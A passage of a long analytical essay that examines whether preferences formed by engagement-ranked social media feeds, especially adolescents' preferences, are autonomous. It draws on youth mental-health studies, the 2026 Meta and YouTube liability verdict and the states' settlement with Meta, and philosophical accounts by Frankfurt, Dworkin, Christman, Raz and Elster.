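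Adolescents are also working out who they are. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought they needed a period of experiment before committing to a career, a faith or a set of values. James Marcia later used the term "foreclosure" for people who commit without exploring, such as a boy who has never considered any job but his father's. A feed could help a teenager explore by showing her lives that nobody in her town leads, or it could cut her exploration short by supplying a ready-made identity at thirteen.

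Some tastes formed in adolescence last for decades. In 2018, the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz analysed Spotify data for the *New York Times* and found that old hits were typically most popular among men who were about 14, and women who were about 13, when the song came out. Most of them first heard those songs on the radio or in record shops, so teenagers formed lasting tastes from commercial sources long before feeds existed.

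### Studies of teenagers who use social media

Much of the evidence on teenagers and social media concerns distress and compulsive use. One of the most careful recent studies, *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), used data on 4,285 American children who were about ten when the project began. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about signs of addictive use, such as wanting to cut down but being unable to.

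Addictive use of social media increased from about age 11 in nearly a third of the children. By the fourth year, this group was 2.14 times as likely to report suicidal behaviour as children whose addictive use had stayed low (interval 1.61 to 2.85). If 3 in 100 children in the low group reported it, between 6 and 7 in 100 would do so in the group whose addictive use increased. Total screen time at the start of the project did not predict these outcomes. Children who spend the same amount of time on their phones may therefore differ greatly in how hard they find it to stop.

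The study does not show that social media caused the distress. The researchers tracked addictive use during some of the same years in which problems could develop, so some children may have turned to their phones because they were already unhappy. Xiao and colleagues also found a higher risk among children with high addictive use of video games, most of which have no feed. That makes it harder to blame ranking in particular.

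Nagata and colleagues (2025) used the same national cohort in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* to study whether social media use or depressive symptoms came first. When a child used social media more than usual for her, she tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is some evidence against the idea that unhappiness always comes first. A third factor, such as bullying at school, could still have led to both.

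Experiments on self-image are better evidence of cause. In *Picture Perfect* (2018), Kleemans and colleagues randomly assigned 144 girls aged 14 to 18 to see either ordinary Instagram selfies or versions retouched to make the women slimmer and smoother-skinned. Girls who saw the retouched pictures felt worse about their bodies, particularly if they often compared themselves with others. Thai and colleagues (2023) asked half of a group of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks, and those who were asked to cut back felt better about their appearance and weight. Neither experiment isolated the effect of ranking, because the researchers chose the pictures in the first and participants cut down on everything in the apps in the second.

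Ranking affects which teenagers see such pictures most often. Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal Meta study that asked 1,149 teenagers how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what the app showed them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of what they saw was material related to eating disorders or harsh judgements of bodies, compared with 3.3% for the rest. Meta's researchers said they could not tell whether the material or the unhappiness came first. The pictures may have made these teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered over such pictures and received more. In the second case, the feed would be responding to an insecurity it had not created, though it might still worsen that insecurity.

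Amnesty International has tested the software's part in this loop. In 2023 it reported on automated TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts that had signalled no such interest. Dittmer (2026), writing on behalf of Amnesty in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, says its later research found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some involving suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes these findings and points to its content rules and user controls. The European Commission has since reached a preliminary finding against the company on similar grounds.

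These tests show how TikTok responded to accounts that kept watching sad videos. Each account had one strong interest, while a child might also watch football and her friends' jokes. In the 2026 audit of divisive topics on TikTok, cooking videos crowded out most of the other material for accounts that watched both. The tests can't show how sad videos affect a real 13-year-old, who might find comfort in them, become sadder, or get bored and scroll on.

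A long experiment could show how ranking affects teenagers' tastes if it enrolled 13-year-olds who were new users, randomly gave them a ranked or a chronological feed, and kept notifications, like counts and autoplay the same for everyone. Without such an experiment, claims that feeds form adolescents' tastes rely mainly on studies of adults, general knowledge about adolescents, and correlations.

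### The verdict in Los Angeles

Courts have had to decide what harmed particular teenagers without waiting for that experiment. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old identified in court filings as KGM. She had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that she said the apps led her to use them compulsively and contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

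The jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages because the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Meta's share of the $6 million was 70%. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous.

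Kaley's lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps were the only or main cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta had argued that her troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that it was more like television than social media. Its records showed that she had spent an average of one minute a day on Shorts, which has an endless feed. Both companies said they would appeal.

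The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told the jury to disregard the content of the posts and videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so the case had to rest on design. Kaley's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also rejected the companies' argument that the First Amendment's protection of speech shielded them. Meta's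 appeal could still change the outcome.

The instruction about content limits what we can conclude about ranking from the verdict. A chronological feed can also go on for ever, play videos automatically and send notifications all night. An engagement-ranked feed differs in how it chooses posts, and that choice is hard to judge without looking at the posts. The jury could decide that the apps had made it hard for Kaley to stop, but it couldn't consider whether they had shown her so many flawless faces that she came to want one.

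No second Los Angeles jury has ruled on these questions. The next two teenagers selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). By early November, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with two more before opening statements.

### How the states' trial ended

The largest case, brought by American states against Meta, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and was settled eight days later, before a verdict. The states had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta put profits ahead of safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending its record when the trial ended, according to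 the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to about $17 billion over ten years, but $5 billion of that depends on similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. Some accounts give the total as $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas. Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement sets no legal precedent.

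*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists most of the changes for users under 18. *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (National Law Review) reports the prompts shown during scrolling.

| Part of the app | Change for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Time | Limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift; a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling |
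| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Approval from others | No numbers of likes or reactions |
| Appearance | No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Choice of posts | A non-personalized feed as an option |

Most of these terms affect how long teenagers use the apps or how they compare themselves with others. Only the term in the last row changes how posts are selected, and teenagers have to opt in to it. The privacy group EPIC objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to keep young people on the app, and argues that the non-personalized feed should have been the default.

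The settlement will also make it hard to learn which feature matters. If teenagers sleep better or feel less anxious in 2027, the cause could be the time limits, the hidden like counts or the quiet hours at night. Teenagers who switch to the non-personalized feed will probably differ from those who don't, as users who had chosen X's chronological feed differed from other users.

### Harm and ownership

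In a negligence case, a court considers whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so helped cause an injury. The court does not consider whether the injured person was acting on preferences that were their own. Suppose a boxing club lets a keen 15-year-old spar without a helmet and he is badly hurt. The club is negligent, but that is no reason to conclude that his love of boxing was not his own. A person can also acquire a taste through manipulation without suffering an injury that a court would recognise.

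Even if the Los Angeles verdict is right, it doesn't settle whether Kaley's wish to be on Instagram, or to look a certain way, was her own. The most relevant reported testimony came from a former therapist, who said that social media and Kaley's sense of self "were closely related". That could mean that Kaley had found somewhere to express herself, or that her view of herself depended on the likes she got. The therapist leaned towards the second, adding that activity on the apps could "make or break her mood".

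### Testing a self that is still forming

Kaley testified that she did not have the negative feelings associated with body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters. If she is right, that is a reason to suspect the apps. But few nine-year-olds have a settled view of how they want to look, so comparing her feelings before and after can't show that the apps replaced such a view.

The endorsement test is less reliable for adolescents whose tastes form on feeds. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl spends much of her free time watching videos about luxury clothes and, on reflection, approves of her interest. If she formed her ideas about what is worth admiring between eleven and fifteen, while watching the same videos, her approval is weak evidence that the interest is autonomous. An adult who takes up the same interest at forty can at least judge it by values she held before she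 started using the feed.

The history test has a different problem, which is that it is unclear which version of an adolescent should judge how her preference arose. At ten, she would have rejected much of normal growing up, since many ten-year-olds find the idea of kissing revolting. At fifteen, she judges the process by standards that it may have given her. At thirty, she will have more distance, but nobody can consult her yet, and her judgment will partly depend on what she watched at fifteen.

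If values formed in childhood could not be autonomous, no one would be autonomous. A fifteen-year-old also already has values of his own. A boy may have loved his sister and hated bullying since he was six. If two years of clips have taught him to sneer at girls, he can weigh that attitude against those older values, and Steinberg's research suggests that by sixteen he can reason about the conflict roughly as well as an adult if he can think it over in peace. The tests therefore work better when a new taste conflicts with something the young person already cares about. They are least useful for tastes in areas where the young person had no earlier views, and there are many such areas at that age.

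### Three accounts of growing up

Tamar Schapiro's *What Is a Child?* (1999) gives a reason why a child's approval might count for less. Schapiro borrows Kant's description of a land without a government, where people make claims against one another but nobody has the authority to settle them. A young child's motives conflict in a similar way. She wants to finish the game, please her friend and have an ice cream, but has no settled principles for deciding between them, so the motive she acts on does not yet represent her as a whole. An adult may decide for her, but also has a duty to help her become able to decide for herself.

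Schapiro thinks children develop their own way of being a person partly through play, by pretending to be someone else, such as an explorer or a strict teacher. Teenagers do something similar with clothes, music and slang, and a feed gives them an enormous supply of characters to try. But the feed also uses each experiment to predict what they will watch next. If a boy spends a week pretending to himself that he is a bodybuilder, it may keep showing him weightlifting videos for as long as he watches them. This need not trap him. In the donated TikTok histories, regular users' main interests changed from one day to the next, though that study did not look at teenagers in particular.

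Schapiro also allows that a child may gain authority in one part of life before others. A fourteen-year-old who has played the cello since she was five may have firm, well-tested views about music but hardly any about politics. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether adolescents' preferences in general are their own.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argues that children have some rights they can't use yet, such as the right to choose an occupation. He says adults hold these rights in trust, and can violate them in advance by closing off the choice before the child is old enough to make it. He also addresses the puzzle of the missing earlier self. A child's temperament and early likes contribute a little to what she becomes, and the slightly more developed child who results contributes more to the next stage, so there is no moment at which a finished self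 begins to choose.

One question about a taste formed at thirteen is whether the person can revise it later. A boy who picks up chess from his feed can drop it whenever he likes, but a girl who has developed an eating disorder, or missed so much sleep that she failed her exams, has lost options she may want at twenty. Even a feed that shows a teenager fifty kinds of video in an evening could narrow her future by taking up the hours in which she would have learned to draw.

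Claudia Mills points out in a 2003 reply to Feinberg that no upbringing can keep every option open. To become a concert violinist, a child has to practise for thousands of hours that she can't spend on anything else, and if her parents make her sample everything, they close off that career. Feinberg's idea is more useful for identifying serious and lasting losses than for measuring how varied a feed ought to be. It also doesn't settle whether a taste that causes no such loss is the young person's own.

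Andrew Franklin-Hall argues in *On Becoming an Adult* (2013) that age matters even when ability is equal. Most people think it more acceptable to set a bedtime for a sixteen-year-old than for a forty-year-old, even if the two reason equally well and have the same self-control. If only competence mattered, either this would be prejudice or many adults would need guardians. Franklin-Hall thinks the difference lies in their stages of life. In his view, autonomy is valuable because it gives people authority over the course of their lives. The forty-year-old is in the middle of hers, living by commitments she has made, whereas the sixteen-year-old is still preparing and will soon have decades to run her own life.

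His argument concerns what other people may do. It could justify a parent in limiting a daughter's evening on TikTok even if her love of the videos was entirely her own, and it gives no reason to doubt that it was. It also works best for mild, short limits, since two years is an eighth of a sixteen-year-old's life.

### Parents, schools and friends

Children have always acquired tastes they did not choose. A father takes his son to every home match from the age of four, a school makes everyone sing hymns, and a group of friends decides that one band is embarrassing. If a taste is suspect because a person acquired it before she could judge it, these tastes are suspect too, and a love of football that began at four is more suspect than a taste formed on TikTok in adolescence.

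That is a good objection to anyone who thinks an early outside source is enough to make a preference alien. But people don't accept every influence that parents and schools have. Feinberg's essay discusses a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and he worries about what those children lost. A father may hope his son will love football and still do wrong if he refuses to let him try anything else. Comparing feeds with parents only means that the same questions apply to both, so it doesn't exempt feeds.

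Parents can also supply some of the missing history. A mother can tell her son that he used to draw for hours and seemed happier then. Her memory may be selective, particularly if she was the one who wanted him to draw, but it gives him something to compare with his present tastes. A platform's records may go back to his first click and still contain nothing about what he loved before it. Parents can also notice that a child dreads his piano lessons and let him stop, although not all of them do.

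Friends owe a teenager much less than parents do. Their influence can be cruel, and it is hard to separate from the feed's. If a girl becomes interested in skin care because everyone in her class is, and they all learned about it from the same videos, both her friends and the feed helped form the taste. An experiment that changed only her feed would miss the influence that reached her through her classmates.

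A feed may also broaden an adolescent's options when their family has narrowed them. A gay teenager in a hostile town may find people in his feed who are the first to make his life seem possible, and a girl whose parents think science is for boys may find a woman explaining black holes. On Feinberg's view, this counts in the feed's favour, even if the parents hate it.

### What a fifteen-year-old can claim now

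What a teenager wants matters before she turns eighteen, though accounts of childhood as preparation can make it sound otherwise. A fifteen-year-old is already living her life, and some of its pleasures, such as a passionate devotion to a band, may never be as good again. Amy Mullin argues in *Children, Autonomy, and Care* (2007) that even quite young children can govern themselves to some extent, because they care about particular people and activities over time and can act for their sake. If she is right, a girl who has run a fan account for two years and made friends through it has a claim on others' respect that doesn't depend on whether she will be glad at thirty that she ran it.

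International law also recognises such claims. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children the right to seek information, to play, and to have adults take their views seriously according to their age and maturity.

Adolescents need some freedom from adult interference to explore their tastes, because exploring involves trying things that turn out to be silly. If a parent may intervene whenever a taste seems shallow or likely to pass, the child will mostly explore what her parents already like. The developmental research doesn't support that much control. It found that adolescents have trouble restraining themselves in exciting situations, which is a reason to help them stop at midnight but a poor reason to choose their music for them. Many families already make this distinction when they let a boy watch tractor restoration videos that appeal to nobody else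 in the house but take his phone away at bedtime.

Adolescents can also have views about how their tastes should develop. Stocktonia, a local news site in California, spoke to a teenager named Vihaan about the settlement with Meta. He opened his first Instagram account at 12 and said the algorithm had shown him "fearmongering" content about his acne. He wants the non-personalized feed to be the default for people his age. He is only one teenager, and others may prefer the feed they have. But he objects to how the app chose what he saw, and he can do that without knowing who he would have been without Instagram.

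## Whether feed-formed preferences pass the philosophical tests of autonomy

Most adults held some values before they opened their first feed, so the philosophical tests of autonomy should work better on them than on teenagers. The three people below are fictional, and by assumption none of them would have the preference in question without an engagement-ranked feed. No experiment could show this about a real individual.

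Ruth, a bookkeeper, had no interest in birds until her feed showed her a clip of a woman identifying a warbler by its song. She watched to the end, more clips followed, and within a year she was spending her Saturday mornings at a reservoir with binoculars. She was delighted when her brother, a programmer, explained that people who liked the same gardening videos as her had probably liked bird videos too, and that the app kept showing them to her because she kept watching.

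Owen spends an hour most nights watching clips of motorists screaming at one another. He wishes he didn't want to watch them. He has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it within a week.

Three years ago Martin would have told a canvasser that housing and schools mattered most to him, but now he puts crime first. He hasn't noticed the change. If someone asks him, he says crime obviously ought to come first.

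### Approving of what one wants

The endorsement test relies on the ability to stand back from one's feelings and approve or disapprove of them, which Frankfurt (2005) considers distinctively human. A second-order volition is a person's desire for a particular desire to move them to act. Ruth wants her love of birds to get her out of bed on Saturdays, and Martin wants his concern about crime to decide his vote. Owen wants his appetite for the clips to stop moving him, so that appetite fails the test.

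Approving of the desire one acts on is not enough for free will in Frankfurt's sense. In a 1971 passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he says that a person also lacks free will if the agreement between his will and his second-order volitions is "only a happy chance". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains this with Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to be addicted. The addict acts freely when he takes the drug and is morally responsible for taking it, but he lacks free will because it is a coincidence that he wants to have the desire he acts on.

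So it matters what Ruth would do if she changed her mind. Suppose she learned that visitors were disturbing the nests and decided to stay away. If she then stayed at home, her approval had been influencing what she did. If she kept going to the reservoir despite her decision, she would be in Owen's position, and her earlier visits would have matched her approval only by luck.

Whether Owen's preference for the clips counts as autonomous depends on whether he really disapproves of it. A gap between what he watches and what he says he wants wouldn't show that he does, since he might only wish that the clips were shorter or that his wife didn't mind them. He has deleted the app twice, which is better evidence of disapproval.

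Martin is harder to judge, because a political priority rests partly on beliefs. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) considers two ways of extending Frankfurt's test to beliefs. A belief might be a person's own if she wants to have it, or if she wants it to guide what she does. The paper finds neither very plausible. Martin, for example, thinks burglary is rising in his town and would love to be wrong. Under the first version, his belief would not be his own, yet people often hold unwelcome beliefs on good evidence. Frankfurt's test can therefore cover at most the values in Martin's priority, meaning how much weight crime deserves if the facts are as he thinks.

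### When the approval comes from the feed too

Martin judges his priorities by his idea of what a government is for, and he may have picked up that idea from the same clips. One could ask whether he approves of his approval, but the same question would arise about that attitude, and so on without end. Frankfurt initially answered that the series stops when a person commits himself decisively to a desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there was arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his account of this commitment had been "terribly obscure". Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires cannot guarantee autonomy, however many levels are added, because manipulation can produce those desires as well.

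Some philosophers instead judge autonomy by how well all of a person's desires, standards and principles fit together. Christman (1991) replies in *Autonomy and Personal History* that thorough conditioning could produce a perfect fit and maintain it for a lifetime.

Sometimes a higher-order attitude is more suspect than the desire it rejects. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance looks like the one part of her outlook that her upbringing didn't shape, yet by Frankfurt's test it isn't her own.

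Something similar could be true of Owen. Suppose he began to disapprove last spring, when his feed filled with men who rise at four in the morning and call all entertainment weakness. The feed would then have produced both the appetite and the disapproval, and it would be hard to say that the disapproval was more truly his. But perhaps he has hated watching people lose their tempers since he was a boy, because his father often lost his. In that case his disapproval has a much stronger claim to be his own. To decide which is true, we would need to know when he began to disapprove and why.

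### Influences that get round a person's judgement

Gerald Dworkin tried to solve this problem with a second condition. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice 1999) quotes a version in which a person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Dworkin calls the second requirement procedural independence. He wants it to rule out influences that subvert people's ability to reflect, such as hypnosis and subliminal messages, but not those that improve it. He admits that he has no general account of the difference.

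Colburn offers part of a test for autonomy. He calls an influence covert if the real explanation for a person's preference is hidden from her and would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. His example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. Someone who learns of the trick may still want it, but she must either find a reason of her own or regard the desire as a craving the cinema gave her.

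An influence can go unnoticed without being covert. People don't usually notice themselves getting hungry, for example, but nobody thinks this makes their wish for lunch any less their own.

Ruth learned the explanation for her hobby and nothing changed. She likes the birdsong and the long waits, and any explanation of how she spends her Saturdays would have to mention them as well as the app. Owen understands how the app feeds his desire. None of the influence is hidden from him, so if his desire fails Dworkin's conditions, it fails because he doesn't identify with it.

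Martin's failure to notice the change doesn't count against him either, and the way the clips affected him matters more. Suppose burglaries in his town fell from 200 to 150 a year while the burglary clips in his feed rose from one a week to twelve, because he tended to stop scrolling when he saw them. His worry may have grown only because burglaries now came to mind so easily. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and Bonicalzi and colleagues list it among the common weaknesses of human judgement. Martin says he puts crime first because there is more of it. If he learned where that impression came from, he could no longer give it as his reason, so the influence is covert and his priority fails the test.

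But the clips may also have led him to a long report on delays in the courts, which he read and can summarize. In that case, his account of his priority matches the one an outsider would give, and the priority passes the test.

A friend could find out which is true by showing Martin the burglary figures, explaining why the clips appeared, and asking him again a month later. If he still put crime first and gave a reason consistent with the figures, that would count in his favour, but it might not settle the matter, since Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence.

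### What an earlier self would have resisted

Christman's version of the history test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), sets three conditions on how a desire developed. The person either did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The reflection involved must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

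Strictly speaking, Ruth's delight today is the wrong evidence, because these conditions concern how she would have reacted while her interest was growing. A year ago she might have laughed at the idea of standing by a reservoir at dawn. But she could have found that outcome absurd without resisting the process that led to it, and it is hard to see what she would have resisted in a run of warbler clips. She might have resisted if she had mostly watched them at one in the morning, when she was too tired to put the app down.

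Suppose that in the first month Owen saw that the clips were hooking him, thought it was funny and told his colleagues. He was paying attention and didn't resist, so under the original conditions his desire may count as autonomous even though he now detests it. Mele notes that the rationality condition applies only to past reflection, but adds that Christman, in correspondence, said he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too. In later work, Christman asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on it in the light of its history. Owen does, so his desire fails this test.

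The answer for Martin depends partly on when he is asked. Three years ago he might well have objected to an app that chose his political news by where his thumb paused, but today he might not mind. Robert Young held that a person is autonomous if he still identifies with a desire after learning how he came to have it. Christman replies that conditioning can be so strong that a person would still identify with the desire even then. That worry is much stronger for a cult member than for Martin, given how small the average shifts in the field experiments were. Still, his indifference alone is weak evidence of autonomy. It would help to know whether he had any chance to think while his priorities were changing, since forty clips in ten minutes at bedtime leave less room for reflection than the same clips discussed over dinner.

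Christman also argues that no process is unacceptable for everyone, because somebody could autonomously want his choices to be formed that way. This is plausible with feeds. A widower who wants a hobby, and doesn't mind which, might open a new account and follow its recommendations for a month. Colburn makes a similar allowance for someone who has failed to change his own character and knowingly submits to an expert in covert persuasion.

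Owen could try to steer his feed by watching only cycling videos until it stopped showing him angry motorists. Nearly half the participants in the music-player experiment said they deliberately steered the algorithms they used. If Owen came to love cycling this way, software would have helped form a taste he had chosen to develop.

### Enough worth choosing

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his life". He thinks this requires an adequate range of options, the right mental abilities and independence from other people's control. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life, with just enough food to keep him alive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but none of these choices gives him any say in how his life goes.

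P. S. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt rejected the principle that a person is morally responsible only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's examples, someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same act anyway. This view is compatible with Raz's, because Frankfurt was writing about responsibility for a single act and Raz about what it takes to shape a life.

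A feed with ten thousand clips can be rather like the pit if its user can only ever choose another clip. Ruth's hobby gave her choices beyond the feed, and she has joined a club, made two friends there and begun counting ducks for a charity.

Owen's autonomy depends heavily on what else he could do at eleven at night. If he works late shifts in a town where everything closes at nine, and his friends keep in touch only through the app, his options are poor whether or not he loves the clips.

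Martin needs ways of learning what his feed leaves out. On X in 2023, for instance, the algorithmic feed contained far fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological one. If his town still has a newspaper and his wife reads bits of it aloud at breakfast, he has another source. If the paper has closed and everyone he knows gets the same clips, he may not have enough information, however carefully he thinks.

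### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. As Colburn describes it, a person with this kind of adaptive preference wants what she does because she believes something else is out of reach, not because of what her options are like. She is unaware of this process. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which someone recognises the limits on what she can have and deliberately learns to want something within them. He doesn't see character planning as a threat to autonomy.

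The fable doesn't fit most cases in which feeds narrow what people see, because the fox had seen the grapes and knew he couldn't reach them. When a feed quietly stops showing snooker, nobody comes to believe that snooker is unavailable. A viewer who never learns what he is missing has a poor range of options, which is Raz's concern, but he hasn't persuaded himself to stop wanting anything.

Ruth's hobby would be an adaptive preference if she had given up fell running because of a bad knee, told herself that runners were show-offs, and settled on birds without seeing the connection. If her knee healed and she still preferred the reservoir, that would be some evidence against this explanation. If she had instead decided from the start to find something slower to love, she would have been planning her character.

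Owen has not adapted, since he still wants the early nights he can't manage. But after a third failed attempt he might decide that early nights are for dull people. He would then approve of watching the clips and pass Frankfurt's test, though he would be no more in control than before. As Colburn points out, higher-order preferences can be adaptive too.

It matters why housing fell down Martin's list. He may have seen so many clips about failed building schemes that he stopped believing anyone would ever build enough homes, and then decided that housing had never mattered very much. If housing went straight back to the top of his list when a party offered a credible plan, this would be the likely explanation.

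| Test | Ruth's birdwatching | Owen's clips | Martin's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: approval | Passes | Fails | Passes as far as values go |
| Dworkin: independent approval | Passes | Fails for lack of approval | Depends on how the clips affected him |
| Christman: acceptable history | Passes | May pass the original version, fails the later one | Uncertain |
| Raz: adequate options | Passes | Depends on his evenings | Depends on his other sources |
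| Elster: no unconscious adaptation | Passes unless birds were a consolation | Passes for now | Passes unless he despaired of housing |

Owen is the only one who complains, and his is the clearest failure, but simply asking him would reveal it. Martin is content, and settling his case would require knowing a good deal about how his views changed. A platform that investigated only the preferences its users complained about would never examine Martin's.

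### Feeds as a source of self-knowledge

Brown thinks authenticity has several dimensions. One, which is close to Frankfurt's test, requires people to act on the desires they reflectively endorse. Another is self-understanding. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and is miserable without knowing why. She has to realise that she wants to be a painter before she can act on that wish, and a colleague's question may help her realise it.

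Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on clicks and viewing time, which reveal little about what people want to want. Owen's feed does this, but the general claim is a little too strong. A feed with poor information about second-order desires can still serve them by luck, as Ruth's did. Many platforms also use surveys, even if their predictions of the answers are weak.

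Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and rarely thinks about his attraction to men. Hao notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people and begins to wonder how much this side of him matters. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself from algorithms because he thinks a person should make up her own mind about what she thinks and wants. One of his examples is an Amazon wristband that inferred its wearers' emotions from their tone of voice, and he thinks it would be wrong to accept its output without reflection. Brown replies that Hao's feed only prompted a question, which Hao is answering for himself.

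A feed can also mislead someone about who she is. In Brown's example, Farah comes from a conservative Muslim family but considers herself progressive. When her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must be behaving like one, and starts seeing less of her relatives to change that. But the software may have chosen the posts because of the part of London she lives in, in which case she is trying to overcome a trait she never had.

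Martin could make a similar mistake if he noticed all the crime clips. He might conclude that he must be the sort of man who worries about crime, and start acting like one, when the app had shown the clips to everyone in his postcode. His approval of the priority would then rest on a false belief about himself.

Brown's remedy is for platforms to explain their recommendations. If a platform tells Hao that users like him enjoyed a video, he also needs to know whether "like him" refers to his behaviour or his address, and how much each counted. Brown would also give users more control, but he warns that someone whose feed contains only what she asks for may never see something that makes her think again. Ruth, for example, probably wouldn't have asked for warblers. He suggests that platforms could tell users which group they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group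 likes. Many people ignore the controls they already have, but Brown points out that they may not ignore better ones.

### Every taste has a cause

The main objection to all these tests is that no one chooses the influences that form their tastes. Ruth got her love of gardening from her grandmother, who took her to an allotment every Sunday, and she had no more say in that than in the warbler clip. If the hobby she got from her feed is suspect because something outside her caused it, then her love of gardening is suspect for the same reason.

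Christman, who begins by saying that no person is self-made, would accept the premise. So would Bonicalzi and colleagues, who argue that autonomy on any plausible view is compatible with outside influence, even influence that leads people to do things they would never have thought of. According to Christman, Galen Strawson uses a related argument to reach the much more radical conclusion that free action is conceptually impossible. Defenders of feeds shouldn't welcome that conclusion, because although it would put a feed's influence on a level with a grandmother's, it would also mean that users' choices were never free, which would weaken the case for respecting them.

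A better response is that histories differ in how much room they leave for reflection and revision. Both a working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees have causes for their readings, but only the working one responds to the weather. Ruth's judgement likewise has causes and can still affect what she does. Suppose she put her binoculars away for a winter, found that she missed the birds and went back in March. The break would have given her a real chance to find out that she didn't care. If she had instead watched bird clips only in bed, half asleep, and had never gone a week without them or talked about them with anyone, her interest would have had no more causes, but she would have had far less opportunity to change it.

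The reply requires only that reflection can make a difference. This is compatible with a sceptic's correct observation that the ability to reflect has causes too, and that some people were luckier in their schools than others.

What happens after a desire begins can also matter to whether it is autonomous. *Autonomy and History* (Weimer, 2014) notes that philosophers usually look for proper origins, and that Mikhail Valdman has proposed an alternative. Ruth's interest might have started in a stupor at one in the morning and become her own over a year of cold Saturdays when she could easily have stayed in bed.

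The experiment that paid people to use their apps less suggests that most people can change how much time they spend on them. Much less is known about whether people can revise opinions that changed without their noticing. People can't reconsider an influence they don't know about, and most participants in one experiment on X didn't notice the changes to their feeds.

One weakness of the reply is that room for reflection comes in degrees, and no theory specifies how much is enough. The reply also doesn't single out feeds, since a boy raised in a strict sect may have had far less chance to reconsider his beliefs than Martin has. But it does provide a way to distinguish between preferences that all have outside causes, whether an app or a grandmother. A company's motives, or its use of manipulation, may be objectionable for other reasons.

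### One preference and a whole life

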